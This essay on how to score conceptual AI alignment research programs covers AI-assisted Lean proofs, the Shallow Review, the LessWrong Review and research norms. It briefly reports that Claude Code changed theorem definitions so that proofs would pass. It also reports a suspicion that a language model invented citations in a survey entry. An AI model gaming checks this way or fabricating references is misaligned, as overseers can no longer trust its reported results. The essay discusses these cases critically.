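I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

The researchers who offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 published their own four months later, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. One reader, who had begun to fear that the program was stuck, took the proof as evidence that deeper progress was possible.

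Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the proof was wrong after spending about 20 hours trying to understand and improve it, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. With Lorell's help, they showed that the error in one step has no upper limit. They couldn't prove the conjecture themselves, but in numerical searches they never needed a C above about 1.82. In January 2026 they guessed that an automated theorem prover might succeed in the next year or two.

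The conjecture took seven months to prove. In August, after about a month of working with language models, Lorell posted a proof in Lean, the proof-checking program, with C = 1,771. He didn't write it out in ordinary language because he thought it was too ugly for people to read. Another researcher, who had already stated the conjecture in Lean without AI help, connected Lorell's proof to that statement and ran a stricter checking tool, so nobody had to rely on an AI system's account of what had been proved.

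Other people using AI then reduced the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. If the looser latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees only that the strict one's error is below 17.7 bits, which is usually worthless, while a constant of 7 guarantees that it is below 0.07 bits. A separate computer calculation, not done in Lean, showed that the constant must be greater than 2, so the numerical searches had missed the worst cases.

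The two people who knew the theory best had believed a faulty proof for months, so human understanding was a poor check on whether the argument was valid, and Lean was a much better one. But Lean can't show whether the conjecture was worth proving. One researcher who extended the result doubted that it was especially important to the program, and another expected a proof with a large constant to reveal little about why the conjecture is true. Wentworth may therefore still be right about the work of choosing problems and learning from the answers.

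### What is a theorem worth when proofs are cheap?

AI systems have also settled much more famous questions. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least ten years. Each solution cost less than $2,000 and came with a version in Lean. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't reported how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The research group Epoch AI recommends choosing the problems in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

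Mathematicians can learn more from some of these results than from others. An AI system proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known claim about covering networks with loops, by combining methods people had already tried. According to Scientific American, the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes that result as innovative, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

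When proofs took people a lot of work, a theorem was also evidence that the people who proved it were skilled and, usually, that they had come to understand their definitions better. Open Philanthropy's reviewers relied partly on this when they estimated how long a graduate student would need to derive MIRI's results. A machine-written proof that nobody has read is much weaker evidence of either skill or understanding, so counting theorems is no longer a good way to defend a research program. Older theorems keep their value, though. Logical induction would have resolved the same conflict about probability even if a computer had found the proof.

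Reviewers now need to check theorem statements more carefully. In Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician seeking a grant reports that Claude Code sometimes changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, and warns that Lean alone "does not protect you from slop". The applicant proposes that people write the definitions and statements while AI systems supply most of the proofs. This would prevent a model from proving a different theorem without anyone noticing, but people could still choose the wrong definition. The applicant also concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

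When proofs take little effort to produce, researchers can also find flaws in definitions faster. After Lorell's result, a researcher wanted a neater version in which the strict latent must explain at least as much of the connection between X₁ and X₂ as the looser one does. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which X₁ is a coin flip, X₂ is an unreliable copy of it, and h is our remaining uncertainty about X₁ once we know X₂. A looser latent could reveal X₁ with probability λ and otherwise stay blank, which explains a fraction λ of the connection with a redundancy error of only λh. A strict latent can't be blank part of the time, and any strict latent that explains some of the connection has an error of at least h. The strict latent's error is therefore at least 1/λ times the looser one's, so no constant multiple of the looser error can bound it for every λ.

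The researcher agreed that this version was false and started on a weaker one. Lakatos's pupils improved their idea of a polyhedron in much the same way, except that here an AI system supplied the counterexample.

Formal checking can also show exactly where a theory is incomplete. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Lean to study programs that, like FairBot, can read each other's code and have limited resources for finding proofs. For every pair of programs in its experiments, the paper either proves the outcome or marks it as open. All the open cases depend on whether a reasoner can show, within a fixed limit on proof length, that a false sentence has no proof within that limit. Mathematicians or AI systems can work on that question as it stands. The 2014 agenda's broader question is what would happen if a program did something it will not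 in fact do. Nobody has yet stated that question precisely enough for a theorem prover to attempt it.

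## How could a program be scored from one year to the next?

A question too vague for a theorem prover is also hard to score, because nobody has decided what would count as an answer. Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programs made public, but he left open how to keep them. One workable method is for a program's members to write down their commitments at the start of each year, which an outside assessor can then compare with what happened.

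### What to write down

The members would publish a dated document with four parts:

1. The program's hard core, in a few plain sentences.
2. Their open problems, with a description of what would count as solving each one and how much they think it matters.
3. Predictions with dates and probabilities. Rivals, or researchers who belong to no program, should give their own probabilities before anyone has results.
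4. Conditions under which they would quit or move on to something else.

Scoring should separate predictions about the world from forecasts about the research itself. Most of Wentworth's yearly forecasts were about how fast he would get results. These help a funder judge his planning, but a theory can be right even if the results come late. The timing of the questions also matters. Turner's team asked for forecasts about the maze network only after finishing its first experiments.

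Any date for quitting is arbitrary, as Feyerabend would object, but the members would have chosen this one themselves before they knew how things would turn out. They could still decide to carry on, as long as they wrote down why.

A year later, the assessor marks each problem as solved, partly solved, open, redefined or dropped. Redefined problems need the most care. The assessor should record the old and new wording and ask what prompted the change. A change that repairs a failed step in an argument is probably progress, while one that only removes a difficulty is closer to Delta's monster-barring.

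For each prediction, the assessor records whether it came true and who else expected it. The assessor should also record results that nobody planned, which can count as problems solved but not as successful predictions.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are made up. A small group believes neural networks that plan ahead store their plans as lists of subgoals.

| Written in January | Recorded in December |
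|---|---|
| Core: networks that plan store their plans as lists of subgoals | Unchanged |
| Problem 1: define a subgoal for a network that moves one square at a time | Solved. Two outsiders used the definition and agreed on 18 of 20 cases |
| Problem 2: extend the definition to smooth movement | Redefined. The group now asks only about movement with pauses, and gave no reason |
| Problem 3: explain how a network revises a plan | Open |
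| Prediction A: deleting a subgoal from a maze network makes it skip that step | True |
| Prediction B: a chess network stores subgoals in the order it will use them | True |
| Prediction C: a simple translation connects the subgoal lists of two language models | False |
| Quit if two of the three problems are still open after three years | Not yet due |

Suppose the assessor starts at even odds between progress and drift. Each prediction is 70 percent likely to come true if the program is progressing and 30 percent likely if it is drifting, and the three are independent. A success then multiplies the odds of progress by 0.7/0.3, and a failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. With two successes and one failure, the odds are:

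(1/1) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

That is 7 to 3, or a 70 percent chance of progress.

The 30 percent figure assumes that people without the group's theory would have found each prediction unlikely. Now suppose that rivals had made the same three predictions, also at 70 percent. A drifting group could have copied them from common opinion, so each was 70 percent likely to come true either way:

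(1/1) × (0.7/0.7) × (0.7/0.7) × (0.3/0.3) = 1

The odds stay even, although the group's record of successes is exactly the same. Rivals may also share only some of the predictions:

| Which predictions did rivals also make? | Odds of progress to drift | Chance of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| One of the two that came true | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both that came true | 3 to 7 | 30% |
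| Only the one that failed | 49 to 9 | 84% |
| All three | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If rivals also made the two predictions that succeeded, the group's score should fall even though it was right two times out of three, because its only distinctive prediction failed. An assessor who only counted successes would miss this.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of progress would end at 7 to 12, or about 37 percent. The assessor should therefore publish the multiplier, 7/3, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds.

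This arithmetic leaves out the open problems, which can't be converted well into odds, so it is better to print them next to the predictions. In the example, a reader who saw only "70 percent" would miss the unexplained change to Problem 2, which is a warning sign.

### Two records that already exist

The Shallow Review of technical AI safety, by the research consultancy Arb Research, is the closest thing to a yearly survey of the field. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links under roughly 70 research agendas. For each agenda, Arb gives the aim, why it might help, some of the people involved and a list of outputs. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

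The review is good for finding out who is working on what, and whether they have stopped. Arb moves inactive agendas to a "Graveyard" and separately lists organizations that are active but published nothing that year, which helps readers tell a halt from a quiet year.

It is much less useful for measuring progress. The 2025 edition lists 10 outputs each for agent foundations and natural abstractions, and 44 for sparse coding, a method of breaking a network's activity into separate features. These counts depend on each field's size and where Arb draws its boundaries. For example, the website's entry on natural abstractions includes the paper on factored space models, which came out of agent foundations, and the paper by Huh and colleagues, who don't belong to Wentworth's program. The entry has no place to record predictions or whether anyone solved a problem.

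Following an agenda over time is also difficult. According to the review's *Methodology*, the categories are specific to each year. The main division used to be between controlling and understanding models, but in 2025 it was between "black-box" and "white-box" methods. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 and then 800, partly because the field grew and partly because Arb looked harder. Arb also warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

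Arb connects its agendas to a list of alignment problems, based on one David Dalrymple published in 2023. *Orthodox Problems* links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six to the problem that a capable agent has reasons to resist correction. But these links are Arb's guesses about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so an agenda could keep the same links for ten years without making progress on those problems.

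Even a simple list needs checking. In the comments on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work listed three outputs under titles that didn't exist, although the links were correct. The entry also cited a critique that appeared not to exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented the titles and the critique.

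The other record is the Annual Review run by the online forum LessWrong, where much conceptual alignment research first appears. Members judge posts one to two years after publication, when the excitement has faded and flaws have had time to surface. They nominate posts for two weeks, write reviews for about a month, and then vote. Voting is quadratic, so each additional vote for the same post uses more of a member's voting budget than the last.

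*Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, gives the latest figures:

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Chosen as the best | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

The figures for the previous year come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. The delay before voting makes the vote a better record than first reactions, but it measures which posts the forum's members still value. A post could do well because it was correct or because it gave many readers a convenient word. The organizers chose 50 posts in both years, so we can't tell from the number of winners whether the research improved or declined. They also gave more weight to votes from members with more voting power on the site.

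Forum members have also tried methods that come closer to a score. In January 2021, one of them polled readers on how likely 26 claims from the 2019 posts were to be true. Someone could repeat those polls today and see which claims have lost support. More recently, the organizers have let people bet on which posts will do well, but those bets are about votes, not about whether a post is right.

In January 2023 the forum tried to get more reviews of alignment research. The announcement, *Review AI Alignment posts*, reports that many people in the field wanted a better review process. The organizers had hesitated to create an official one, partly because shared standards of quality are hard to set in a pre-paradigmatic field. A commenter doubted that forum reviewers would engage with technical details, since most of them didn't know enough about machine learning. Another participant thought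 academic reviewers spend little effort judging whether a paper's problem matters, because they can check that academics already consider it important. Conceptual alignment researchers have no agreed list of important problems, so the nearest substitute is a program's own list.

### A code of norms for alignment research

A third approach is to score how researchers document their claims. In 2026 Navaie proposed a code with eight principles, including publishing negative results, keeping a register of uncertainties, and having someone independent try to break any major safety claim. The code also includes preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before collecting the data.

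An assessor scores each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if the paper meets the standard, and chooses the lower score when in doubt. Navaie tried this on eight influential alignment papers. A second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83 percent of the 24 scores. That agreement is encouraging, but three papers is a very small sample.

Every group of papers averaged zero for full reporting and for structured accounts of uncertainty. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. The assessor should always publish the individual scores, because even a careful author can misdescribe them.

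The code has a lighter standard for early conceptual work. Researchers only need to label their conjectures, keep a simple register of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. They must also preregister or write a plan of analysis when they make empirical claims meant to steer other people's research. This seems about right for a program like natural abstractions. Wentworth could have explored definitions freely, but would have had to set a threshold for his image editor before building it.

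High scores on this code wouldn't show that a program is progressing, because a drifting group could preregister every study, report every failure and release all its data without settling any questions. Navaie acknowledges that nobody knows whether papers with higher scores hold up better later, and proposes trials to find out.

Navaie says the code builds on *Thoughts in the Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a series of online essays that Nora Ammann began in 2023. According to Navaie, Ammann asks what counts as evidence in alignment research, how to measure progress and which scientific metaphors mislead. She supports preregistration and warns against claims that nothing could refute, but she offers rules of thumb rather than formal norms. Conceptual researchers probably have to answer her questions before they can apply Navaie's code. The code requires them to match the strength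 of a claim to the evidence, but they can't do that for a new definition of agency until they agree on what would count as evidence for it.

### Easy problems and early ideas

The best-known reason to distrust any such score comes from *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), a postmortem of the whole field. It starts from the claim that "streetlighting" has mostly won, meaning that researchers work where progress is easy to see instead of where the hard problems are. Wentworth takes this claim mostly as given. He expects most people in the field to have some explanation of why it doesn't apply to them, and he doesn't try to answer them all.

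A yearly score could make streetlighting worse, because researchers who expect to be assessed each year will prefer problems they can finish before the assessment. Existing records already have a similar bias. Arb tries to include early and obscure work, but concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind people can already write papers about.

The best protection is to have the program's members rank their problems by importance in advance. If they solve five minor problems while the one they called central stays open for five years, anyone can see it. The ranking would also help with Wentworth's case, since outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is avoiding a hard problem or approaching it slowly. It would apply to theorists too, since someone who proves theorems only about idealized agents may also be choosing problems because they are easier to work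 on.

A bad score could also end work on an idea before anyone has had time to develop it. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thinks something like this happened to agent foundations. MIRI had done the most to promote the subject, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed, even though MIRI's decision hadn't refuted anyone's theorems.

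Navaie accepts that strict norms might discourage exploration and thinks this needs study. In the scheme described here, a new program with no predictions has nothing to multiply, so its odds don't change. Its members could spend the first two or three years only recording their core and their problems. If they worry that rivals will ridicule or copy their early guesses, they could publish a hash of their predictions and reveal the text later. They would have to announce how many predictions they had made and eventually reveal all of them, so that they couldn't make fifty guesses and show only the ones that came true.

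### Gaming and small numbers

People rewarded for a measure tend to improve the measure instead of what it was supposed to track, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The simplest way to game a score based on predictions is to make safe ones. Suppose a prediction is 95 percent likely to come true if the program is progressing and 90 percent likely if it is drifting. A correct prediction multiplies the odds of progress by only about 1.06, while an incorrect one halves them. A group that makes only safe predictions therefore has little to gain.

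Rivals could also cheat by claiming to have expected everything, which would deny the program any credit. To discourage this, the assessor should score the rivals' forecasts as well, so that a rival who confidently endorses a prediction gets a lower score if it fails.

Problem lists are easier to game than predictions, because a group can split one problem into ten or describe a problem so loosely that almost anything solves it. Navaie suggests choosing at random which claims an independent team will check, so that researchers can't steer the checkers toward their best work. Random selection would also work for problems a program claims to have solved. Navaie also suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims, and this money could pay for the checks. A rich and determined group could still fake some of its progress.

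The most serious weakness is that one year of one program is a tiny sample. In the invented example, a drifting program has about a 22 percent chance of getting at least two of its three predictions right, and a progressing program has the same chance of getting at least two wrong. An assessor who went by the majority each year would reach the wrong verdict more than one time in five.

Over five years the program would make 15 predictions, and the chance that a drifting program gets most of them right falls to 5 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because predictions from one theory are seldom independent. If A and B in the example both followed from a single fact, they should count as one success, and the failure of C would cancel it and leave the odds even.

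A group that studies neural networks might make thirty predictions a year instead of three if AI agents run its experiments, which would give its assessor a larger sample sooner. A group that works on definitions and proofs can't do this as easily, so its assessor will have to rely more on the list of problems. A funder could ask both kinds of program for a record every year but decide on renewal only every third or fifth year.
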